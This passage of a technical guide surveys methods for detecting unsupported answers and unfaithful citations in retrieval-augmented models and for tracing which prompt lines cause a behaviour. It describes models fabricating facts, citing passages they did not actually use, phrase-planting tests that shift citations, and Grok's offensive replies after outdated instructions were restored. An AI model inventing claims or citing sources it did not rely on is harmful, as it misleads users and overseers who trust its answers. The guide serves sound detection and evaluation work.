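where $y$ is the label, π is the share of unsupported answers, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $\Delta p$ and $\bar p$ are the difference and average of the two firing rates. The information grows with the length of the answer, until the feature becomes common enough to appear in most answers. On RAGTruth's questions, pooling over the whole answer gave an AUROC of 0.884, against 0.810 for the last token alone.

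Because the final score is a sum, an engineer can see which features raised it and find the tokens where they were most active. In Llama3.1-8B, one feature responds to unsupported numbers and times, such as "at the age of 34" when the passage gives no age. Another responds to words repeated from the passage and lowers the score.

Xiong and colleagues tested a third feature, which activates on precise numbers missing from the passages, by editing the source. One answer said a medal's renewed eligibility began on 1 January 2021, but the article didn't give the year. The feature stayed active when they added 2023 to the article and weakened when they added 2021. So it responded to the mismatch and not just to dates, at least in the few examples the researchers selected.

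When the researchers steered the model by setting the feature for unsupported numbers and times to zero, the model still invented an age. When they raised the feature to a high value, the model wrote "an unspecified age". The feature seems to act more like a warning than a cause of fabrication, so switching it off could make the answers worse.

The SAE mainly adds readability. Raw activations performed about as well in the same pipeline when the detector could use many dimensions, but SAE features held up better when it could use only a few. An ordinary probe is a good first thing to try for a team that just wants a score.

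### Using the flags to correct answers

Xiong and colleagues also asked Llama2-7B to revise 450 of its RAGTruth answers. In one prompt they told it that the answer contained hallucinations, and in another they also listed the suspect words.

| Who judged the answers | Original | Revised after a warning | Revised with suspect words listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.3-70B | 43.8% | 42.2% | 39.1% |
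| GPT-4o | 37.8% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 64.4% | 60.4% | 58.9% |
| People (45 answers) | 71.1% | 62.2% | 55.6% |

The percentages are the share of answers with hallucinations. The share fell in all four rows, but the judges' figures for the original answers differ by far more than any revision changed them. In the human sample, the number of answers with hallucinations fell from 32 to 25. The experiment also needed a control in which the model revised its answers after a general request to check them, because some of the gain may come from a second attempt. Most of the answers with hallucinations still had them after revision, so software should check a revised answer again before sending it to the customer.

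### Reading a closed model's answers

Developers who use a closed model can't see its activations, but they can run its finished answers through a small open model and read that model's activations instead. Tan, Huang and colleagues did this in *InterpDetect* (2025), using Qwen3-0.6B to check answers that GPT-4.1 mini wrote about company financial reports. They calculated ReDeEP's scores for every sentence across all 448 attention heads and 28 feed-forward layers, removed overlapping measurements, and trained a classifier on the remaining 341. Their software flags an answer if any sentence looks unsupported.

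Qwen didn't write the answer, so a high parametric knowledge score can't show that GPT-4.1 mini relied on its memory. The detector is in effect a text classifier that uses a language model's activations as inputs.

The small detector reached an F1 of 0.754, close to GPT-5's 0.769 on the same answers. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, and the two differed widely on both. The detector caught 94% of the unsupported answers with 63% precision, while GPT-5 caught 66% with 92% precision. The detector would suit a team that has people to review flagged answers, and GPT-5 would suit one that blocks them automatically. Calculating the detector's scores took 42 seconds per example on one GPU, which is too slow for live chat.

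The labels also limit what the result shows. The researchers used LettuceDetect, a trained text classifier, to mark the unsupported words, and kept an answer only if at least one of two language-model judges gave the same verdict. The test therefore measures agreement with text-only tools, on answers where those tools mostly agreed with each other.

*Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) tested seven reading models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Their AUROCs on RAGTruth ranged only from 0.814 to 0.837, and the smallest model reached 0.825. The inputs included the score of an existing text classifier, HHEM-2.1, so these results can't be attributed to activations alone.

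Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, bring the previous section's comparison of runs with and without passages inside the reading model. They process the same answer both ways and subtract the final-layer activations at each token:

$$\Delta h_i = h_i^{\text{with}} - h_i^{\text{without}}$$

A supported token should change more coherently when the passages are present. But once an answer has stated "14 days", later words may draw on that statement instead of the passage. CORTEX therefore also subtracts the changes at earlier answer tokens, weighted by attention:

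$$c_i = \Delta h_i - \sum_{j<i} a_{ij}\,\Delta h_j$$

A classifier takes both vectors, and a final step smooths the scores so that neighbouring tokens tend to get the same label. On RAGTruth's questions, CORTEX detected unsupported tokens with an AUROC of 0.924 to 0.937, depending on the reading model, compared with 0.888 to 0.908 for an adapted RAGLens. The two performed about equally on whole answers. CORTEX is the better choice for highlighting words that may be unsupported, if a team can run two passes and has labels for individual words.

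### False citations and the role of memory

ReDeEP treats strong feed-forward activity as a sign that an answer is unsupported. Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for citations in *FACTUM*. They had two Llama models write reports from up to 15 documents, with a source number after each claim, and examined the activations at that number. They counted a citation as false if the cited document didn't support the claim.

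FACTUM uses four scores. One compares the citation with the source text that the model attended to, much like ReDeEP's external context score. Another measures attention to the first token of the input, which some researchers think helps models combine information. The other two use the updates that attention and the feed-forward layer add to the residual stream:

$$\text{force} = \lVert v_{\text{ff}}\rVert, \qquad \text{alignment} = \frac{v_{\text{attn}}\cdot v_{\text{ff}}}{\lVert v_{\text{attn}}\rVert\,\lVert v_{\text{ff}}\rVert}$$

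Correct citations had greater feed-forward force in both models. Dassen and colleagues suggest that memory was confirming the retrieved text. This finding is a fair objection to blaming every unsupported answer on reliance on memory, but it doesn't overturn ReDeEP's results. ReDeEP measures changes in predicted words across a whole answer, while FACTUM measures the size of an update at a single citation digit. Choosing a source number is also a different task from stating a fact, and a large update needn't contain a remembered fact.

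The alignment result is less certain. Correct citations had higher alignment in the 3-billion-parameter model, but in the 8-billion-parameter model, whether they had higher or lower alignment depended on which of three classifiers the researchers used. They had only 107 false citations from the larger model.

FACTUM's best AUROC was 0.737. At that setting, about a third of the citations it flagged were false, compared with roughly a fifth of all citations. A simple measure of uncertainty in the model's token probabilities reached 0.671. P(True), which asks the model that wrote the answer whether it is true and reads the probability of the word "True", did no better than guessing, at 0.481. FACTUM was not compared with a separate judge or a trained text classifier. The labels came from Llama-3.1-70B acting as a judge, which agreed moderately well with people.

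### Comparison with text-only detectors

The table gives the strongest language-model judge or trained text classifier in each comparison. RAGAS splits an answer into short claims and has a language model check each one.

| Detector | Dataset | Activations from | Answers from | Result | Strongest text-only rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | RAGTruth | Llama2-7B | Same model | AUROC 0.746 | RAGAS, 0.729 |
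| ReDeEP | RAGTruth | Llama2-13B | Same model | AUROC 0.824 | P(True), 0.800 |
| ReDeEP | RAGTruth | Llama3-8B | Same model | AUROC 0.752 | RAGAS, 0.678 |
| RAGLens | RAGTruth | Llama2-7B | Same model | AUROC 0.841 | RAGAS, 0.729 |
| RAGLens | RAGTruth | Llama2-13B | Same model | AUROC 0.896 | P(True), 0.850 |
| RAGLens | Dolly | Llama2-7B | Same model | AUROC 0.876 | RAGAS, 0.665 |
| InterpDetect | FinQA | Qwen3-0.6B | Same model | F1 0.747 | GPT-5, 0.844 |
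| InterpDetect | FinQA | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-4.1 mini | F1 0.754 | GPT-5, 0.769 |
| Proxy analyzer | LLM-AggreFact | Gemma-2-9B | Several models | Balanced accuracy 69.9% | MiniCheck-FT5, 75.0% |
| CORTEX | RAGTruth questions | Qwen3-8B | Several models | AUROC 0.908 | None tested |
| FACTUM | NeuCLIR 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | Same model | AUROC 0.737 | P(True), 0.481 |

RAGLens outperforms the methods it was compared with in all three of its rows, but those methods were weak. Sun and colleagues ran RAGAS with GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now well behind the best judges. RAGLens was also trained on RAGTruth's labels, while the judges were only prompted. Xiong and colleagues included a trained text classifier, a fine-tuned Llama2-13B, but on Llama2-7B's answers it was less accurate than a prompted judge. For P(True), which asks the model about its own answer, Xiong and colleagues report 0.850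 on Llama2-13B, compared with 0.800 in Sun and colleagues' tests. At the higher figure, P(True) outperforms ReDeEP.

MiniCheck-FT5, a text classifier built for fact-checking, beat all seven of Singh and colleagues' detectors by 5.1 to 7.9 percentage points on data that those detectors weren't trained on. This suggests that builders should start with a good text classifier or judge. A white-box detector is most worth considering when a team already runs an open model and can reuse its activations. Running a separate model to get activations loses that advantage, because it has to process all the text again.

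### Transfer to other models and subjects

A detector can score answers from many models, but it must be retrained if the reading model changes, because SAE features from one model have no fixed counterpart in another. ReDeEP's copying heads don't transfer reliably either. Tan and colleagues found no clear relationship between copying behaviour and external context scores in Qwen3-0.6B. Singh and colleagues report steady results across six answer-writing models, but their data had lost the labels showing which model wrote each answer. They formed the groups artificially, so the breakdown isn't evidence that a detector transfers between those models.

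Changes of subject and task can cause large drops. Xiong and colleagues trained RAGLens on one dataset and tested it on others, with these AUROCs for Llama2-7B:

| Trained on | RAGTruth | AggreFact | TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.881 | 0.802 | 0.764 |
| AggreFact | 0.533 | 0.833 | 0.612 |
| TofuEval | 0.775 | 0.616 | 0.785 |

AggreFact contains summaries, TofuEval contains summaries of meetings, and RAGTruth mixes several tasks. A detector trained on AggreFact performed close to chance on RAGTruth. Within RAGTruth, a detector trained on summaries scored 0.825 on questions, but one trained on descriptions of structured data scored only 0.539 on summaries.

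Signals can reverse direction on longer passages. Singh and colleagues trained on source documents cut to 1,200 characters, then tested on documents averaging about 3,000. Six to nine of their signals reversed, depending on the reading model. The size of feed-forward updates reversed in every model, which is another reason not to treat high feed-forward activity as a fixed sign of hallucination.

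### What a builder needs

These methods require the weights of a model that can process the answers. RAGLens also needs an SAE trained on that model. Xiong and colleagues found public SAEs for several Llama models but had to train their own for Llama2-13B and the Qwen3 models.

The builder also needs labelled answers from the live system, so that the questions and passage lengths match those the detector will see in use. Public data can help with initial training but can't show how well the detector works on that system. If 2% of answers are unsupported, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20 of them, and each one the detector misses lowers the measured recall by about five percentage points. It is more efficient to label many of the answers that the detector rates likely to be unsupported and a random sample of the rest, then weight the results to match normal traffic.

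The builder should use those labels to set the threshold, because a threshold from a balanced benchmark will produce too many false alarms when bad answers are rare. The builder should recheck the threshold after changing the reading model, the prompt or the passage length.

A system that flags unsupported answers also needs a way to handle them. For a question about returns, the assistant could show the customer the policy text instead of its own answer. A person could review flagged answers to less routine questions. If the model revises a flagged answer, a different checker should assess the new version, since the revision may remove the words that triggered the detector without fixing the error.

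A team that can fine-tune its model can also train a detector together with it. In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) attached a small detector to a middle layer and added its error to the usual training loss. Llama2-7B's hallucination rate on their test fell from 57.0% to 13.3%. Half of the test questions had no relevant passage, so some of the gain came from declining to answer. Training on reference answers without the detector didn't bring the same improvement.

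Ridder and colleagues also used facts from after the models' training, so the models could not answer correctly from memory and had to use the passages or make something up. A detector trained on such data still needs testing on facts the model already knows, where its memory and the passage can agree or conflict.

Most of the labels used to train these detectors measure whether an answer agrees with the passage, even if the passage is wrong. Suppose the retriever finds an outdated policy with a 30-day limit. A detector that reproduces these labels perfectly will pass an answer that repeats the 30-day limit and flag one that gives the correct 14-day limit from memory. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the retrieved text is accurate, and Furumai and colleagues warn that their method may flag useful information from outside the passages. The shop therefore has to check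 its documents separately, for example by removing expired policies from the search index.

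## Checking whether a citation shows where an answer came from

Suppose the shop's assistant tells a customer that the limit is 14 days and cites the current returns policy. The policy gives 14 days, so a good detector of unsupported answers will pass this one. However, the model may have recalled the number from training and then cited a passage that happened to match. The answer is correct today, but if the shop changes the limit to 21 days, a model answering from memory will still give 14 and may cite the updated page.

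Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, separate two properties of a citation. A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also helped cause the model to make the statement. They call it post-rationalization when a model answers from memory and then cites a passage that fits. For example, a model might answer that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cite a passage containing that fact, and the output would be identical whether the model used the passage or answered from memory. Even the citation detector that Dassen and colleagues built tests only for correctness.

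### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite its sources. They took a short phrase from a cited statement, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different document and asked the question again. The phrase alone doesn't support the statement. When the new answer repeated the statement, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was a random document and 57% of the time if it was a relevant one that the first answer hadn't cited.

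The experiment lacked a control without the planted phrase. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) added one and subtracted the control's citation rate. On Qwen2.5-7B, planting a phrase in an uncited passage moved the citation in 9.1% to 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia text, and in 2.9% of cases on a set drawn from the web. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

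The control matters most when the answer already cites the altered passage for another sentence. Counting any citation of that passage gave rates of 79% to 90%, which would look alarming without the control, where the rate is 100% by construction. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than that model, although the study could have missed changes smaller than about seven percentage points.

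These tests show that the model can choose a citation based on matching words, but not that the answer came from memory. The model may have used the Ledger article and then cited the wrong passage.

### What triggers a citation inside the model

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each question once with a document that answered it and once with a distractor of similar structure. Then they copied activations between the runs and measured $d$, the score of the bracket that opens a citation minus the score of the full stop that ends the sentence:

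$$\text{effect} = \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{distractor}}}{d_{\text{relevant}} - d_{\text{distractor}}}$$

An effect of 1 means that the copied activation fully restored the preference for citing.

The question asked for Uganda's capital, which one document gave as Kampala. Copying the activation at "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citing behaviour, even though the question was worded the same in both. That activation seems to encode whether the name also appeared in the document. The activation at the answer was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing relies heavily on matching names and may run in parallel with producing the answer.

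This fits the planting results, but van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't show that the two processes are separate. They also studied only one model, mostly with one document per prompt. In one test, making the components they had found 20% stronger restored over 90% of missing citations. That gives a developer some control over how often the model cites, but it doesn't make the citations faithful.

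### Changing a value in every passage

A black-box experiment can test the source of the answer more directly. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, applied the edit from the four-run test, such as changing 14 to 21, to hundreds of answers:

1. Find a number that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, but not in the question.
2. Replace it with a false value throughout the passages, including their titles.
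3. Ask the question again with the rest of the prompt unchanged.
4. If the model gives the false value, label the claim as coming from the passages. If it repeats the original value, label the claim as coming from memory. Discard the case if it gives neither.

When the edited passages gave 1866 as the start of the Seljuk Empire, Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037 and cited two of them. In another case, it used the edited date and answered 1967 for the first iPhone. That answer is wrong, but its citation is faithful because the date came from the cited text.

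Abbas and colleagues used 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions with long answers, and gave each model five passages per question.

| Model | Claims from memory / claims labelled | Rate | 95% interval | Memory claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 / 498 | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 / 417 | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 / 456 | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% | 36 of 38 |
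| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 / 426 | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 / 420 | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 / 446 | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% | 66 of 70 |

The rate generally rises with size among the Qwen models, but Llama has a higher rate than a Qwen model nearly twice its size. The four largest models cited passages about as often when they answered from memory as when they used the passages.

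The rates also depend on how far the edit moves a date. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was 2 to 5 years away, 8.2% at the default of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the small edits give the fairest estimate. Qwen2.5-14B gave the false value but objected to it in 140 cases, about a quarter of its records. The table counts these as coming from the passages, and leaving them out would raise that model's rate to 20.0%.

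The edit shows which source the model follows when its memory and the policy disagree. An answer that follows the edit doesn't prove that the original answer came only from the passages, because if memory and the policy both gave 14 days, either might have been enough.

### How unedited titles doubled the rate

In the first version of the experiment, Abbas and colleagues changed the text of the passages but not their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might contain the false year 2029. A model that answered 2016 could have read it in the title, but the researchers counted the answer as coming from memory.

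Human reviewers revealed the error when they disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, 15 of them because of it. The corrected protocol edits titles and excludes values that appear in the question. The rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 12.4% to 6.5% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama.

### Ten ways to find these claims without the edit

Abbas and colleagues then tested whether ten methods that need less compute could identify the claims they had labelled as memory using the edit. They reimplemented the published methods instead of running the original software.

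| Method | What it measures | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence at the disputed token | How much the passages change the predicted token | 0.789 |
| Entropy change at the disputed token | How much the passages change the model's certainty | 0.788 |
| ConSens | Likelihood with and without the passages | 0.699 |
| Sufficiency | Likelihood with only the cited passage | 0.674 |
| Sentence likelihood | The with-and-without contrast, averaged over the sentence | 0.669 |
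| Leave-one-out, total | Sum of the drops from removing each passage | 0.615 |
| Leave-one-out, largest | Largest drop from removing one passage | 0.613 |
| Necessity | Drop from removing the cited passage | 0.594 |
| Entailment | Whether a passage supports the claim | 0.514 |
| TrustMargin | Likelihood margin between memory and passages | 0.462 |

The entailment checker, a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another, did no better than chance. Abbas and colleagues argue that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer, so the support check passes. That holds for ordinary retrieval but doesn't fully explain this result. After the edit, none of the 35 memory claims from Qwen2.5-7B had its value in the cited passage, compared with 96.5% of the cited claims that came from the passages. Searching the passage for the number would have separated the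 two groups almost perfectly. The checker missed a contradiction in the text it was given, so it failed here partly because it was weak at comparing numbers.

Removing passages works poorly because the same fact may also be in other passages or in the model's memory. This redundancy also makes leave-one-out scores misleading. ContextCite, which Abbas and colleagues ran as published, reached only 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B.

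The best two methods look only at the token where the disputed value appears. Entropy, $H = -\sum_w p(w)\log p(w)$, is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. The detector computes it without and with the passages:

$$\Delta H = H_{\text{without}} - H_{\text{with}}$$

A small change suggests that the model was already confident. Averaging over a whole sentence dilutes this signal with words that aren't in dispute. But in a live system, the token to examine isn't known in advance. When the software scored every eligible number in the answer and used the most suspicious score, AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

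### Knowledge is not use

The contrast works because it detects what the model already knew. In the edit test, 13.2% of the 220 claims that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without passages came from memory, compared with 2.9% of the 205 that it couldn't. Prior knowledge therefore raises the risk of answering from memory more than fourfold, but the model still followed the edited passage in 191 of the 220 cases.

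Among claims the model could already produce without the passages, the detector's AUROC was only 0.651. Measurements taken at the disputed token with the passages present were no better than chance on five of the six models. When the prompt contains the answer, the model's confidence is high whether or not it could have produced the answer without the passages.

### When flagging pays

Suppose a false flag costs one unit, because someone checks a sound citation for nothing, and a missed memory claim costs $c$ units. If a share $p$ of flags is right, the average gain per flag is

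$$pc - (1-p) = p(1+c) - 1$$

Flagging therefore pays only when precision is above $1/(1+c)$. The best precision that Abbas and colleagues observed was 0.45, on Qwen2.5-14B.

| Cost of a miss, $c$ | Precision needed | Gain per flag at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.25 | +0.80 |
| 5 | 0.17 | +1.70 |

Abbas and colleagues conclude that the detector isn't accurate enough to act on. That is right if the two kinds of error are equally bad, but with the errors weighted 3 to 1, flagging reduced the total weighted error for Qwen2.5-14B by 32%. Flagging gave no reduction for three of the other models and less than 8% for the remaining two. The precision of 0.45 is also inflated, because it comes from a set in which one claim in five was from memory. At the 13.3% rate in the main results, a detector with the same recall and false positive rate would have a precision of about 0.33.

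### Activations and larger models

Abbas and colleagues tested output probabilities and acknowledge that activations might hold more information. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes on the activations of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of up to 0.96 when only memory or only the passage could supply the answer, and 0.77 to 0.81 when the passage contradicted memory.

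So activations can carry a signal about an answer's source even when the passage is present. When the sources contradict each other, however, anyone can tell which one the answer came from by comparing it with the passage. In a harder test, the correct answer appeared in an otherwise unrelated passage, and the linear probe's score fell to 0.724. When both sources contained the answer, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage, but there was no independent label to check this against.

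In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared activations with and without a passage to detect whether it had been in the training data. The AUROC was 0.71 to 0.95, depending on the model. This method again measures exposure, and they warn that it doesn't identify the source of a particular answer.

A builder could also ask the model where its answer came from. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested such reports in four models with up to 32 billion parameters. Swapping the document after the model had answered never changed its report, but transplanting the stored keys and values for the question and answer always did. The report therefore depends on information stored while answering, though that information might record only that relevant evidence was available. The experiment also can't show how often such reports are right, because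 the researchers kept only runs that began with the expected report.

The largest model Abbas and colleagues tested had 14 billion parameters, so their rates may not apply to today's leading models. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) compared a set of models that includes leading ones and found that they usually adopted the passage's answer when it conflicted with their own knowledge. GPT and Claude kept their own answer more often than the other models did, and GPT-5.4 pointed out the conflict most often.

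### Running the edit on a sample

Builders can measure the rate on their own system now, even with a closed model, because they only need to edit the passages and generate one new answer per claim. The shop could take saved prompts whose answers gave the 14-day limit and change every mention of it, including "two weeks", to 21 days in the text, titles, tables and any other field the model sees. The instructions and any worked examples should stay the same, because going from no examples to four raised Abbas and colleagues' measured rate from 5.4% to 12.6%.

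The shop should also rerun some unedited prompts to see how much answers vary by chance, and count objections separately from answers that accept the new limit. If 16 of 200 labelled answers keep the old value, the rate is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 13%. Abbas and colleagues discarded 19% to 24% of cases, so the shop would need to start with about 260 cases to end up with 200.

The sample estimates how often the system answers from memory, but it can't show which answers outside the sample did. If the rate is too high for something as important as a returns limit, the software can copy the limit straight from the current policy into the reply.

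## Working out which part of a written prompt causes a behaviour

Editing written instructions can show which of them cause a behaviour, just as editing retrieved passages shows whether an answer depends on them. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted offensive replies on X after an update restored outdated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI's engineers ran ablations (experiments that remove one thing to see what changes) and blamed three lines. According to the company's statement, quoted in Willison (2025), the lines told Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The quoted passage gives no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed or whether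 any would have done harm alone.

### The procedure

Suppose the shop's assistant keeps telling customers to phone the store about returns, although its prompt contains the policy.

1. Turn the behaviour into a yes-or-no question that a single reply can answer. "Is the assistant unhelpful?" is too vague, but "Does the reply tell the customer to phone?" works. Keep the question fixed from then on, so that every batch of replies faces the same test.
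2. Run the original prompt about 30 times with the live system's settings and count the replies that show the behaviour.
3. List the parts of the prompt that might be responsible and rank them.
4. Edit one part, leave everything else alone, and run the new prompt the same number of times.
5. Do the same for the parts that rival explanations would blame.
6. Repeat the successful edit with fresh runs, then try it on other questions, including some that the old prompt handled well.

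Thirty runs are enough to detect a large effect. If the behaviour occurs at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ in two batches of $n$ runs, the standard error of the difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

With 30 runs of each prompt and rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 13 percentage points, so a difference of less than about 25 points could easily be chance. Trying a dozen edits makes it more likely that at least one will appear to work by chance, so an edit that seems to work needs a second batch of runs.

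Small effects, like the 3% drop from Claude Code's length limit, take far more runs to detect. A team would need about 4,200 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 60% to 57%. Anthropic reports that the length limit lowered performance in combination with other changes to the prompt. A test that adds a line to an older or shorter prompt can therefore miss the harm. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's prompt.

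### Gradient saliency

Testing each line of a 100-line prompt 30 times takes 3,000 runs. Ranking tools try to shorten the list of suspects.

The Learning Interpretability Tool's *Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, a tutorial from Google, demonstrates a module that colours each part of a prompt by its estimated influence on a chosen part of the answer. The estimate comes from a gradient, which measures how much the log-probability of the chosen text $y$ would change if the starting vector $e_i$ of prompt token $i$ moved slightly. Two common scores are

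$$s_i = \lVert \nabla_{e_i}\log p(y)\rVert_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad s_i = e_i\cdot\nabla_{e_i}\log p(y)$$

The module adds up the scores of the tokens in each word, sentence or paragraph. Scores of the first kind are never negative, so a long sentence can outrank a short one just because it has more tokens. Computing either kind of score requires the model's weights.

In the tutorial's main example, a small Gemma model is given a prompt with three worked examples of recommending dishes. The model then recommends quiche to someone who can't eat eggs. The heatmap gives the most weight to the task instruction, followed by the "Analysis" line in each example. Of those lines, the one with the most weight is in an example about onion soup. It correctly notes that the diner dislikes onions, but the next line mistakenly recommends the soup anyway. When the developer corrects that recommendation,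 the model's answer improves.

The developer used the map to find the right example, but the map didn't mark the faulty line as the strongest influence, and it looked much the same after the correction. Elsewhere in the tutorial, moving two instructions to a later position changed the map dramatically but barely affected the answer. In an arithmetic problem, removing some distracting notation concentrated the map on the right numbers, but the model still got the sum wrong. So either the map or the behaviour can change without much change in the other. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to a token's vector, but rewriting a line is a large change. A heatmap is useful for choosing which line to edit first, but it can't show that an edit will work.

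### Single removals and the doctor's patient

Removing part of a prompt and rerunning the model measures how the output actually changes. *PromptExp* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this one token at a time, a method called leave-one-out. It also offers two scores that need only text, so they work on closed models. One measures how much the answer's meaning changes, and the other measures how few words the old and new answers share. The meaning-based score did best on a sentiment-classification task. Both scores register any change in the answer, even one unrelated to the behaviour under investigation. A developer who wants to know why the assistant tells people to phone should instead count the replies that do so.

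Removing one part at a time also fails when parts of the prompt can substitute for each other, such as retrieved passages that repeat the same fact. Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *JOPA*, give the example "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". The model can infer "doctor" from "patient" and vice versa, so both words get low scores and "his" gets the highest.

Their method, JoPA, looks for a group of $k$ tokens whose joint removal does the most damage. If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the original answer and $m$ a mask that hides exactly $k$ tokens, the aim is

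$$\max_m\; p(y\mid x) - p(y\mid m\odot x)$$

Trying every group of tokens is impractical because a 500-token prompt has about 20.7 million groups of three. JoPA computes one gradient, masks the $k$ tokens with the largest values, and then repeatedly tries swapping a masked token for an unmasked one. It keeps a swap if the original answer becomes less likely. With enough steps, it reaches a group that no single swap can improve, although a better group may exist.

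Chang and colleagues tested JoPA on two 7-billion-parameter models, with three tokens masked. On news prompts, masking the tokens JoPA chose cut Llama-2's length-adjusted probability of giving the original answer to 60% of its starting value, compared with 91% for tokens chosen by single removals and 94% for random tokens. On counselling questions, Vicuna's probability fell to 78% with JoPA and 81% with single removals. JoPA optimises almost exactly this measure, so some advantage is built in. Masking JoPA's tokens also changed the wording and meaning of the answers more, though again only slightly more on Vicuna.

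JoPA took about 15 seconds per prompt, while the single-removal software took 20 to 30 minutes. Much of that gap probably comes from the software, since scoring the original answer without each token takes only one pass per token.

JoPA requires a choice of $k$ and access to the model's weights, but a developer can apply the same idea to a closed model by removing related instructions together. If the shop's prompt contains one instruction to refer refund questions to staff and another to have customers phone about money, deleting only one may change nothing, while deleting both would reveal their effect.

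### Automating the search

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, automated the whole procedure in a system called CHIVE. It works in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The target model answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers, picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time, and writes a yes-or-no question to detect it.
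3. **Investigate.** The investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments. Each one edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and compares the rates. A separate model answers the yes-or-no question for every reply.
4. **Verify.** A judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

An investigation costs roughly $1 to $2 in fees for the models that run it, excluding the cost of running the target. In the more thorough version, screening costs $0.20, the experiments $0.96 and verification $0.75. Verification uses five judge samples, but Karvonen and colleagues think one would probably be enough. A developer who already knows which behaviour to investigate can also skip the screening, and the two savings together would bring the cost to about $1.10.

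The system sometimes makes bad edits. In one set of 1,637 edits, about one in eight failed to give the same result when another agent repeated the edit from a description. Of the rest, about one in ten changed more than one thing. So a person should compare the old and new prompts before accepting an explanation.

### A mistake caused by two names

In one investigation, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a 50-line animation script. The script contained a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, that multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. Gemma's explanation gave the range of `randomNum(10, 2)` as 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. This mistake appeared in 26 of 30 runs, and in 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`.

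| Edit | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| `max` and `min` become `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Only `max` changes, to `a` | 17% |
| Only `min` changes, to `offset` | 7% |
| They become `multiplier` and `offset` | 10% |
| They become `range` and `offset` | 20% |
| They become `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| The function appears without the rest of the script | 93% |
| A comment explains what each parameter does | 73% |
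| The user asks the model to look for bugs | 43% |

The model uses the range implied by the names instead of doing the arithmetic. It still makes many errors when the names are `upper` and `lower`, which have a similar meaning. The rest of the script has no detectable effect.

Here the two names interact in the opposite way from "doctor" and "patient". The error mostly occurs only when both names are present, so changing either one removes most of it. The separate falls of 70 and 80 points add up to 150, far more than the 83-point fall from changing both. Someone who tested only `max` would have concluded that it was the whole cause.

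The investigator's summary is less reliable than its counts. In it, the investigator rejected the idea that the model avoided mentioning a bug to stay helpful, even though asking for bugs halved the error rate. The 14-point fall after adding a comment could be due to chance. Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured effects of edits as ground truth, because the written explanations may be partly wrong.

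### Can internal tools predict which edits will work?

Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs. All four had helped develop the oracles, and three had also helped develop the NLAs, so they had little reason to want a negative result.

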